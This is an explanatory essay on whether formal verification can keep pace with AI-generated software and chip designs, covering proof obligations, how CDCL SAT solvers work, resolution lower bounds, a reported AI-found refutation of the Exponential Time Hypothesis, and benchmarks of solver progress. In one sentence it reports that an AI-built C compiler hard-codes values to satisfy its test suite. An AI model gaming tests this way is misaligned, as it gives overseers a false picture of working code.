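# Can formal verification keep pace with AI-generated code and hardware?

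## Generating systems and proving them correct

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. The system may be a program, a communication protocol or a digital circuit. The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. The model is the mathematical description of the system used in the proof, and it always leaves something out. For example, a proof about a program usually assumes that the processor works as its manual describes.

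Proofs written by hand are slow and expensive, so engineers have mostly reserved them for systems where a mistake would do serious damage. Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, the engine that decides who may access what, and Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Both examples come from *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by the developers of Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models also write machine-checked proofs. AI systems now produce programs and chip designs faster than people can read them. Verification "has not kept pace", as Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of the British research agency ARIA.

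### One function, tested and proved

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, throwing away the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. It needs a function for the position halfway between `lo` and `hi`. In Java:

```
int midpoint(int lo, int hi) { return (lo + hi) / 2; }
```

A reasonable specification is that whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the result m satisfies lo ≤ m ≤ hi. A programmer might test the function on a few easy pairs and then on thousands of random positions in a list of a million entries, and every test would pass. But a Java `int` has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647, so larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. With lo at 1.5 billion and hi at 2 billion, the function returns −397,483,648, and the search tries to read an entry that does not exist. No test on a list shorter than about a billion entries can expose the fault.

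A verification tool combines the function and its specification into a proof obligation, a logical statement that must be proved as part of verifying the system. Here the obligation is that for all 32-bit numbers lo and hi, if 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, then lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi, where "+" is the machine's addition, which can wrap around. A solver shows that this statement is false by finding values of lo and hi that violate it.

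The usual fix is to compute `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which can be proved correct in a few steps. The difference hi − lo lies between 0 and the largest `int`, so it does not wrap. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo. Adding lo gives a result between lo and hi, which also fits. This proof covers all 2.3 quintillion permitted pairs, which would take 73 years to test at a billion per second. However, it establishes only that the function meets the specification, and a function that always returned `lo` would meet it too.

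Specifications for larger programs can be nearly as short. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives one for a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The specification requires that decompressing the compressed data return the original, for every input under a gigabyte and every compression level. The essay also describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler boots Linux, but nobody has formally verified it, and according to the essay it hard-codes some values to satisfy its test suite. A program fitted to a fixed set of tests can still fail on other inputs, but a proof covering all inputs rules out such failures if the specification is right.

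### From code to a checked result

Real programs have many proof obligations. A tool reads the code and the specification and generates one for each array access that must stay in bounds, each loop that must preserve some property, and each guarantee that one function must provide to another. For chips, the input is RTL (register-transfer level) code, which engineers use to describe digital circuits, and the typical obligation is to prove that the circuit can never reach a forbidden state.

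Automatic solvers handle most of these statements. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The tool gives the solver the negation of the obligation, so "unsatisfiable" means no counterexample exists. SMT solvers extend the idea to integers, machine words and arrays. When automatic search fails, people or AI models write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle.

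A verification attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no result if the solver runs out of time or memory. In the last case, the code may be wrong or merely hard to reason about.

Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs that can have bugs, so many write out a proof certificate, a record of their reasoning that a small separate program can check. Proof assistants work similarly. A kernel of perhaps a few thousand lines checks every step, so nobody has to trust whatever produced the steps, which matters a good deal when an AI model produced them.

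### How fast AI writes code and chips

The largest counts come from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. Its users made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) that month, over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. These counts measure activity rather than the quality of the code.

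Independent researchers find a smaller share. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, attributed 6.7% of non-bot commits in the projects it followed to AI agents in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December. Both shares are rising steeply, but they differ partly because the census counts commits rather than pull requests, and it can only attribute commits that carry an identifiable trace of an agent.

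Code output is growing even faster inside the AI laboratories. Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure seems to be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September, some seventeen times January's figure, and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday, but it warns that code volume is easy to gather and hard to interpret.

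Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the company's merged code to its model Claude as of May 2026 and identifies human code review as a new bottleneck. In a retrospective test, automated AI review of every change would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

Chip design has started to move the same way. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that went from a 219-word requirements document to the layout of a working processor in 12 hours. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reported an accelerator for language models, with 5,129 floating-point units, produced in 80 hours. It estimates that the normal route to manufacture takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million. The comparison is somewhat generous to the agent,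 since the accelerator is a single block running on a reprogrammable chip. A missed bug is far worse in a manufactured chip than in most software, because the chip cannot be patched and a set of masks for a leading-edge process costs more than $30 million.

The agent checked its designs by simulation. It generated 918,000 test cases for a small unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, which is thorough by ordinary standards. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, so the tests covered about one in twenty trillion.

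### What "keeping pace" means

A rough cost model makes the question answerable:

**work = artefacts × obligations per artefact × cost per obligation + re-proof after changes + human time**

An artefact is any unit somebody wants verified, such as a function, a library or a circuit block. Verification keeps pace if the people and machines available each month can handle the work that arrives that month without weakening the specifications, since anyone can keep up by proving less.

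Suppose 30,000 changes a day, roughly Anthropic's peak, each raise 50 obligations, and each obligation takes one second on one processor core. The total is 1.5 million core-seconds a day, which 18 cores could handle. On the same assumptions, all of September's commits on GitHub would have kept about 142,000 cores busy. GitHub added 4 million cores this year to cope with AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Computing power would hardly be an obstacle if every obligation were easy and every commit came with a specification.

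If one obligation in a thousand runs for an hour before the solver gives up, Anthropic's hypothetical daily workload rises by 5.4 million core-seconds, more than three times the computation for all the other obligations, and 1,500 obligations time out. If each timeout takes an engineer an hour to sort out, the company needs nearly 190 people who do nothing else. Spending five minutes per change checking that the specification states the right requirements would add another 2,500 hours of human work a day. Even when the average solver time per obligation is low, a few hard cases and the human work can determine whether verification keeps pace.

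The work of re-proving changed code is harder to estimate. A change to one function can invalidate proofs about every function that calls it, and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that proofs found by heuristic solvers often break when the solver is updated or when someone rewords a specification without altering its meaning. But software companies already repeat automatic checks on a huge scale. Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic that mentions some 25 million code checkouts a day for automated testing, around 800 for each merged change even at the September peak. Repeating proofs at that rate would be a familiar kind of expense if each proof were cheap to run, but not if each were expensive.

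### Breadth, depth and a thousand times more computing

The invented bill combines two kinds of growth, breadth and depth. Breadth means many independent proof obligations, so doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the number of proofs completed in a given time. Depth means a single obligation that is hard in itself, such as a property of a whole processor that no one knows how to break into pieces. Extra machines then have to work together on one search.

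If they cooperate perfectly and 1,000 times more computing is available for one proof obligation of size n, how much larger an obligation they can handle in the same time depends on how fast the computing required grows with n. Size might be measured in lines of code, circuit elements or steps of execution.

If cost is proportional to n, the answer is 1,000 times larger. If cost grows with n², the size grows by the square root of 1,000, about 32 times. If cost doubles with every m added units, it is proportional to 2^(n/m), and the new size n′ has to satisfy 2^(n′/m) = 1,000 × 2^(n/m). Taking logarithms gives n′ = n + m log₂ 1,000, or about n + 10m. The thousandfold increase has turned into an addition. For an obligation that starts at size 100, with m = 5:

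| How cost grows | Size within reach with 1,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| With the square of size | about 3,200 | 100,000 |
| Doubling every 5 units | about 150 | about 200 |

The gain depends heavily on m. If m were 100, so that cost doubled only every 100 units, the same thousandfold increase would take the obligation from 100 to about 1,100. An algorithm that raises m can therefore help more than any plausible purchase of hardware.

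Parallel cores are not perfectly efficient. Speedup is sequential time divided by parallel time, and efficiency is speedup divided by the number of cores, so a thousand cores at 10% efficiency give a speedup of 100. The linear case then grows 100-fold and the quadratic case tenfold. The exponential case, which benefits least from extra cores, also loses the smallest share of its gain to inefficiency, growing by about 6.6m units instead of 10m.

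The size of a real proof obligation also doesn't determine how hard it is to solve. A solver may handle a formula with millions of variables in minutes and fail on another with a few hundred, so the three curves are better read as possible regimes than as forecasts.

The most effective way to handle depth is to turn it into breadth. Splitting the system of size 100 into ten parts of size 10 reduces the work on the exponential curve from 2²⁰, about a million units, to ten times 2², which is 40. Each part can be verified on its own machine, and changing one part leaves the other nine proofs valid as long as its interface still holds. However, every part now needs its own specification, strong enough for its neighbours to rely on and weak enough for the part to satisfy. Finding these specifications has traditionally been skilled human work, and how much of it AI models can take over directly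 affects the human term in the cost model.

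## How a SAT solver searches, and why its cost can explode

However finely engineers split a system, each part still has its own proof obligations. Most obligations that machines settle automatically go through a SAT solver at some stage. The solver receives the negated obligation as a list of clauses. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true only if every clause contains at least one true literal.

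Circuits fit this format once a translator gives each intermediate signal its own variable. An "or" gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes three clauses. The clauses (¬x ∨ z) and (¬y ∨ z) make z true when either input is true, and (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) makes z false when both are false. A million such gates become about three million clauses. Even 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments, which is too many to try one by one. Nearly all leading solvers instead use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which guesses some values, works out their consequences, and turns each contradiction into a new clause.

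### A complete run on seven clauses

```
1.  ¬c ∨ d
2.  ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e
3.  ¬d ∨ ¬e
4.  c ∨ d ∨ f
5.  c ∨ ¬f
6.  a ∨ e
7.  a ∨ b
```

The solver starts with a decision, say that a is true. Every clause is already satisfied or can still be satisfied in more than one way, so nothing follows yet. It then decides that b is true, and again nothing follows. When it decides that c is true, clause 1 can hold only if d is true, so the solver sets d to true, a step called unit propagation. With a and d both true, clause 2 forces e to be true, which makes both literals of clause 3 false and creates a conflict.

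It now works backwards to find out which choices were to blame. Clause 3 failed because d and e were both true, and clause 2 was the reason for e. The resolution rule combines two clauses that contain the same variable with opposite signs, and drops that variable:

(¬d ∨ ¬e) and (¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e) give (¬a ∨ ¬d)

The new clause must hold whenever the two original clauses hold. If e is true, the left clause requires ¬d, and if e is false, the middle clause requires ¬a or ¬d. The solver stops resolving once the new clause contains only one variable that got its value after the latest decision. Here that variable is d, because a has had its value since the first decision. The solver stores (¬a ∨ ¬d) as clause 8.

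Next the solver jumps back to the earliest point where clause 8 forces a value, right after the decision on a. This undoes the decisions on b and c, although b had nothing to do with the conflict. A plain backtracking search would keep b, try c as false, fail again for much the same reason, then set b to false and repeat both failures. With twenty irrelevant decisions between a and c, a plain search could repeat both failures about a million times.

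With a still true, clause 8 makes d false, clause 1 makes c false, clause 5 makes f false, and clause 4 fails. Resolving clause 4 with clause 5 gives (c ∨ d), and resolving that with clause 1 gives d. The solver adds this as clause 9, which depends on no decision, so it undoes even the decision to make a true. Clause 9 makes d true, clause 8 makes a false, clause 3 makes e false, and clause 6 fails. There are no decisions left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the obligation behind it is proved.

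Longer runs also include restarts, in which the solver drops all its current decisions but keeps the clauses it has learned. If it had restarted after the first conflict and picked a again, clause 8 would have made d false immediately. A restart lets the solver escape a bad early choice with little computation. Learned clauses pile up, though, and each one slows propagation, so solvers frequently delete those that seem least useful.

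### Where the time goes

*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, traces this design to two solvers from around 2000. GRASP combined conflict analysis, learning and long jumps back. Chaff made the combination fast on large formulas, mostly through better bookkeeping.

The solver's main trick is to watch only two literals per clause. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot be in conflict or force an assignment, so the solver can ignore it. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver searches the clause for another literal to watch. If it finds none, the other watched literal must be true; if that literal is already false, the clause is in conflict. The solver can therefore leave a clause with a hundred literals unexamined while most of its variables change value. Backtracking requires no updates to the watched literals, because they remain valid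 when the solver removes assignments.

Chaff also introduced a way of choosing the next decision variable that takes little computation. Each variable has a score that rises when the variable takes part in a conflict, and all scores decay over time. In the example, the first conflict would raise the scores of a, d and e, but not b. If scores shrink by 5% per conflict, each increase loses half its value after about 14 conflicts. The solver therefore tends to choose variables from recent conflicts, which works well when the contradiction involves a small part of the formula.

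Even so, most of the running time goes into propagation. Chaff's designers reported in 2001 that it took over 90% of the time on most problems, and it usually still takes the largest share. A single decision can force thousands of values, and for each one the solver has to visit the clauses that watch the newly false literal. Conflict analysis, by comparison, examines only the clauses involved in one conflict.

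Visiting clauses involves very little arithmetic but a lot of waiting for memory. The clauses are scattered over hundreds of megabytes, far more than a core's fast cache memory holds, and the order of visits depends on values the solver has only just derived. A read from main memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, or several hundred processor cycles, so a core that had to wait for each clause in turn could visit only about ten million a second. Solvers reduce the waiting by keeping one literal of each clause in the watch list and skipping the clause if that literal is true. The inferences also form chains. In the second conflict above, the value of f depended on c, which depended on d, so extra arithmetic hardware could not have derived f before the other two.

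Shrinking the formula before searching often helps. The variable f appears only in clauses 4 and 5, so a solver can replace both with their resolvent, (c ∨ d). It can then eliminate c in the same way, which leaves d, and propagation finishes the refutation without any decisions. However, eliminating a variable with ten positive and ten negative occurrences could replace 20 clauses with 100. Solvers therefore limit elimination, typically to cases where the formula does not grow. They also interrupt the search to simplify again using the learned clauses, and may put limited effort into finding equivalent variables or hidden parity and counting constraints.

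### A proof can be too long to find

The run above amounts to a proof. Listing its resolution steps gives:

```
2 and 3          give  ¬a ∨ ¬d        (clause 8)
4 and 5          give  c ∨ d
   with 1,       gives d              (clause 9)
6 and 3          give  a ∨ ¬d
   with 8,       gives ¬d
   with 9,       gives the empty clause
```

The empty clause can never be true because it has no literals, so deriving it refutes the formula. Whenever a plain CDCL solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its run contains such a refutation, so it needs at least as many steps as the shortest refutation. If that refutation takes 10²⁵ steps, better branching scores cannot reduce the number, and a thousand perfectly cooperating cores would still have 10²² steps each.

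Learning shortens proofs. Plain backtracking produces tree-like resolution proofs, which must derive a clause again every time they use it, while a CDCL solver can derive a clause once and reuse it. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* notes that the difference in proof length can be exponential. In theory, CDCL with restarts can come close to the length of the shortest resolution proof, but only if it makes the right decisions. Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that finding a resolution proof of roughly the shortest length is NP-hard, so a solver may be unable to find a short proof in practical time even when one exists.

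For some very simple statements there is no short resolution proof at all. The pigeonhole principle says that n pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n − 1 holes. Let p12 mean that pigeon 1 sits in hole 2, and so on. For three pigeons and two holes, the claim that they do fit takes nine clauses:

```
p11 ∨ p12       p21 ∨ p22       p31 ∨ p32
¬p11 ∨ ¬p21     ¬p11 ∨ ¬p31     ¬p21 ∨ ¬p31
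¬p12 ∨ ¬p22     ¬p12 ∨ ¬p32     ¬p22 ∨ ¬p32
```

The top row puts every pigeon in a hole, and the other two rows forbid sharing. A solver refutes this instance immediately. Eleven pigeons and ten holes need only 110 variables and 561 clauses, but plain CDCL solvers tend to get stuck at about that size or slightly above. Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to refute the formula grows exponentially with n, while the formula grows only as n³.

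Beame and Pitassi later found a shorter argument that any refutation needs at least 2^(n/20) steps for large n. It uses the assignments that fill every hole and leave one pigeon out. On these, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole j", so every clause can be rewritten without negations. Any refutation must then contain a clause with at least 2n²/9 literals. Now call a clause long if it has at least n²/10 literals. If a refutation had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, some variable would appear in at least a tenth of the long ones, because there are fewer than n² variables. Putting that variable's pigeon in its hole satisfies those clauses and leaves a smaller pigeonhole problem. After about n/3 such placements, no long clauses remain. But about two thirds of the pigeons do, and the refutation of their smaller problem would still need a clause of about n²/10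 literals, which is a contradiction.

People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they count, but resolution can count only by going through cases. Most of these cases are copies of one another because the holes are interchangeable, and symmetry breaking removes the copies. A tool can assume that pigeon 1 is in hole 1, since the holes can be renamed to make this true, then that pigeon 2 is in hole 2, and so on. Once it adds these assumptions as clauses, no hole is left for the last pigeon, and propagation alone finds the contradiction. The tool must first detect the symmetry, though, which is harder in a netlist of a million gates than in a puzzle.

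A stronger proof system also works, such as extended resolution, which lets a proof define new variables as abbreviations. In 1976, Cook used it to reduce the problem from n pigeons to n − 1. His proof moves any pigeon in the last hole to the last pigeon's hole, then discards the last pigeon and the last hole. New variables describe the new arrangement, and repeating the step gives a proof whose length grows only as about n⁴. Systems that reason with inequalities can prove the result more directly by adding up "at least one hole per pigeon" and "at most one pigeon per hole" to get the contradiction n ≤ n − 1.

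Useful definitions are hard to find automatically because only a tiny fraction of the possible abbreviations help. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) covers extended resolution, other rules that go beyond resolution, and satisfaction-driven clause learning, a variant of CDCL that searches for steps using such rules. Plain CDCL remains the default because each of its steps takes so little computation. For a formula that contains a hidden counting argument, a better encoding or a stronger rule can help more than adding any number of machines.

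### What complexity theory rules out, before and after October 2026

NP-completeness suggests a limit on every SAT algorithm, not just the family covered by Haken's theorem. Cook and Levin showed in the 1970s that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no solver can run in polynomial time on every formula.

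This affects verification because a circuit can contain a hard problem. For example, a tool could be asked to prove that a small circuit multiplying two numbers greater than 1 never outputs a given 600-digit number. If that number is the product of two large primes, finding a counterexample means factoring it. But NP-completeness concerns the worst formulas of each size, as the size grows without limit. It puts no lower bound on the time needed for any particular formula, or for the formulas that real programs and chips produce. It also doesn't establish how slow the worst case is. Even if P ≠ NP, the worst-case running time could be 2^√n, which is far less than 2ⁿ for large n.

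For a sharper estimate, computer scientists have relied since 1999 on Impagliazzo and Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula (one with at most three literals per clause) in 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. If this is true, then even with the best possible algorithm, the worst-case running time doubles each time a certain fixed number of variables is added, or sooner.

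The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for clauses of any fixed length. Both laboratories have proofs checked in Lean. The OpenAI proof that Lean checked covers a slightly slower running time than the company's paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), but one that still refutes ETH. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder version that implies ETH, falls with it.

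These algorithms look nothing like CDCL. Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The clauses (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₂ ∨ x₃) have five satisfying assignments, but they share x₂, so one cannot count each clause's solutions separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times x₂ plus T times x₃. Summing over all assignments now gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this value and the slope of the line, −2, to recover the count at T = 0, which is 5. Large formulas need polynomials of high degree, many values of T, and a way of handling the links that remain, and most of the proof is about limiting the computation these require together.

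The lower bounds on resolution do not apply to this method because it does not produce resolution proofs. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses need resolution refutations of size exponential in n, so the new algorithms must be faster than every plain CDCL solver on those formulas once n is large enough.

Here "eventually" means only for impractically large formulas. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the number of steps would double with every √log n / log log n added variables. That is about every 1.4 variables for a formula with a million variables, and about every 2.6 for one with 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Older algorithms for 3-SAT already guarantee about 1.307ⁿ steps, which also doubles every 2.6 variables. The true constants are much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that for formulas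 with a bounded number of clauses per variable, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment until the formula's size is a number with more than a billion binary digits.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reduces the input size at which the algorithm starts to beat the best earlier methods, but that size is still far too large to matter in practice. With as many clauses as variables, improvements to the construction lower it from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is still 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Better tuning cannot bring this down to a practical size, because Majdoddin also proves that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm of the same broad design gains an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

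The theory has needed only a small change. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves all formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new running times are consistent with it, and many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. When clauses may have any length, it is still unknown whether an algorithm can beat 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) notes that not even a 1.99999ⁿ algorithm is known for such formulas. The October results give engineers no reason to choose a different solver today, but they are a warning against treating a hardness conjecture as a permanent fact.

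### Why industrial formulas are often easy

For a thousand variables, an upper bound of 1.307ⁿ steps is about 10¹¹⁶, yet CDCL solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. They fail to solve some small formulas, including random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, near the point where such formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Adding auxiliary variables to an encoding multiplies the number of possible assignments, but in practice it can make the formula faster to solve.

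The usual answer is that industrial formulas have a "hidden structure", but researchers disagree about what it is. One candidate is community structure. If every two variables that share a clause are linked, the variables in an industrial formula tend to form clusters with few links between them, as one would expect of a chip built from modules, while those in a random formula are densely linked throughout. Clustering correlates with solving time, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Mull, Fremont and Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas with strong communities can still require exponentially long resolution proofs, since the hard part may lie inside one cluster.

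Other researchers look for properties that guarantee a limit on solving time. A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once they have values, propagation or some other fast method settles the rest. If a formula has a known backdoor of 20 variables, it can be solved with about a million quick checks, one for each way of setting those 20, even if it has a million other variables. Treewidth measures how closely a formula resembles a tree, and a formula with treewidth w can be solved in roughly 2^w times its length. These bounds are proven, but only for algorithms designed around the property in question. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* makes the same distinction, noting that the correlations guarantee nothing about the next formula and that the proven bounds generally do not explain what CDCL does. Many real formulas also have a treewidth far too large for the bound to be useful.

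A simpler explanation is that most properties engineers check are true for local reasons. The corrected midpoint function stays in range because of three lines of arithmetic, whatever the other million lines of the program do. The contradiction then involves only a small fraction of the clauses, and a solver that keeps returning to its recent conflicts is likely to stay within that fraction. This explanation fits how CDCL works better than treewidth does, but it is hard to test because one knows how short the proof is only after finding it.

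Selection must play some part too. Developers tune solvers on collections of industrial benchmarks, and engineers who hit a timeout rewrite the property, change the encoding or split the design until the solver finishes. The resulting formulas are easy partly because people made them so. Designers also prefer circuits and programs that they can reason about themselves, and these tend to have short proofs. Code from an AI agent that only had to pass its tests has been through neither kind of selection, so the solver's record on human designs may overstate how well it will do on such code.

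## How much faster SAT solvers have become

SAT solvers work far better on human designs today than they did in the 1990s, because researchers have improved the algorithms and computers have become faster. When solving time grows exponentially with problem size, a better algorithm can help far more than a faster computer, so it matters how much each has contributed.

### Old solvers on new machines, new solvers on old ones

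Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured the two effects separately. They set a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III against a 2019 server whose Xeon processor ran at 3 GHz. On each machine they ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, with 200 problems, 900 seconds per problem and 512 MB of memory. All the solvers were sequential, so the server's extra cores made no difference. The numbers of problems solved were:

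| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New hardware raised the average number of problems the old solvers solved from 53 to 80. New algorithms raised the average on the old machine from 53 to 94. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, but the difference was small. The old solvers on the new machine and the new solvers on the old machine both reach 124 if a problem counts whenever any of the three solvers solves it.

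The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other. On the 2019 machine, the old solvers solved an average of 27 more problems than on the old machine, and the new solvers solved 97 more. One possible explanation is that running time grows exponentially. A faster processor lets every solver take roughly the same multiple of search steps, but a solver whose running time doubles more slowly can solve more additional problems with those steps. Tuning may also contribute. MapleSat solved the most problems on the new machine but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it strongly for modern hardware.

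Some techniques help only on a fast machine. Donald Knuth's plain backtracking solver, which learns no clauses, solved 6 problems on the old machine without preprocessing and 4 when a preprocessor simplified the formulas first. On the new machine, it solved 4 without preprocessing and 45 with it.

The choice of problems affects all these numbers. Some recent competition problems were too large for the 1999 machine, so the researchers used a set from competitions in 2009 and 2012. The comparison therefore misses any gains modern solvers have made on very large formulas. Modern solvers on the modern machine also solved over 95% of the set, so a better solver could score only slightly higher.

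### Thirty years of winners on identical machines

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) tracks the progress between those two dates by running past winners of the SAT competitions, patched for modern compilers, on identical 2016 servers with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The paper responds to a claim by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the designers of GRASP, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades.

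Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, extended the comparison to the 2023 winner and to a set of 5,355 problems from the competition's anniversary track. Some of the results are:

| Solver | 2022 problems (400) | 2023 problems (400) | Anniversary problems (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat, 2006 | 147 | 125 | 2,700 |
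| Glucose, 2012 | 201 | 156 | 3,199 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Solvers improved greatly over the whole period on every problem set, but only a little in most single years. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 problems from the 2022 set, and the 2022 winner solved three fewer than the 2021 winner. Bigger jumps came every three to five years. One followed the arrival of preprocessing in the mid-2000s, especially the variable elimination described in the previous section. A later jump, which appears in 2016 or 2019 depending on the problems, came partly from more aggressive elimination and partly from local search, which starts with a complete assignment and flips variables to satisfy more clauses.

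The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, beat the previous year's winner by 53 problems on the 2023 set, yet it trails both Kissat versions on the 2022 set. It owes its win to bounded variable addition, which introduces a new variable where this saves clauses. For example, the six clauses

(a ∨ d), (a ∨ e), (b ∨ d), (b ∨ e), (c ∨ d), (c ∨ e)

become five with a new variable x:

(¬x ∨ a), (¬x ∨ b), (¬x ∨ c), (x ∨ d), (x ∨ e)

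This is a limited form of extended resolution, a proof system that makes the pigeonhole principle easy to prove. The technique does well on formulas that encode "at most one of these" naively, and the 2023 set may have had an unusual number of such formulas. Competitors have to submit their own problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams sent problems that suited the same techniques.

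Biere and colleagues, the museum's curators, acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition, as organisers or participants, and that developers tune new solvers on old competition problems. Their best defence is that recent solvers also win on the 2002 and 2011 sets, which developers are unlikely to have tuned a 2022 solver for. Evidence from outside the competition, some of which they cite, is less consistent. Dutertre found improvements over MiniSat on formulas from an SMT solver, but the solvers ranked differently than in the competition, whose second-best solver came seventh. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the 2016 to 2020 winners on optimisation problems that require a series of related SAT calls, and found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. Many verification tools also make long series of related calls, so competition results may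 overstate how much these tools have gained from newer solvers.

### How the same progress can look like a factor of two

In *GaloisSAT*, Kim, Portner and colleagues (2026) report much less progress over the same period. According to them, the 2025 competition winner is only about twice as fast as MiniSat, the 2006 winner. Their measure is PAR-2, the average running time when each unsolved problem counts as twice the time limit. With the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, each timeout counts as 10,000 seconds.

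The museum's data give almost the same factor. On the 2022 problems, MiniSat 2006 spent 131,637 seconds on the 147 problems it solved and left 253 unsolved, while Kissat-MAB spent 265,782 seconds on 284 and left 116:

```
MiniSat 2006:     (131,637 + 253 × 10,000) / 400  =  6,654
Kissat-MAB 2021:  (265,782 + 116 × 10,000) / 400  =  3,564
```

MiniSat's PAR-2 score is 1.9 times Kissat-MAB's, although Kissat-MAB solves nearly twice as many problems and the extra ones are those MiniSat could not finish. By the same measure, even Grasp, which solved 7 problems, is only 2.8 times slower than Kissat-MAB. A program that solved nothing would score 10,000, which is also about 2.8 times Kissat-MAB's score, so the ratio cannot go higher on this set. A faster solver also cannot improve its score much without solving new problems. If Kissat-MAB had solved its 284 problems instantly, its score would have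 fallen only to 2,900.

An invented example shows how strongly the ratio depends on the other problems and the time limit. Suppose that an old solver needs 100,000 seconds for a certain problem and a new solver needs 10, a true speedup of 10,000. The set contains nine other problems on which the two solvers perform equally:

| The nine other problems | Time limit | Old PAR-2 | New PAR-2 | Ratio |
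|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve each in 10 seconds | 100 s | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Both solve each in 10 seconds | 5,000 s | 1,009 | 10 | 101 |
| Neither solves any | 5,000 s | 10,000 | 9,001 | 1.1 |

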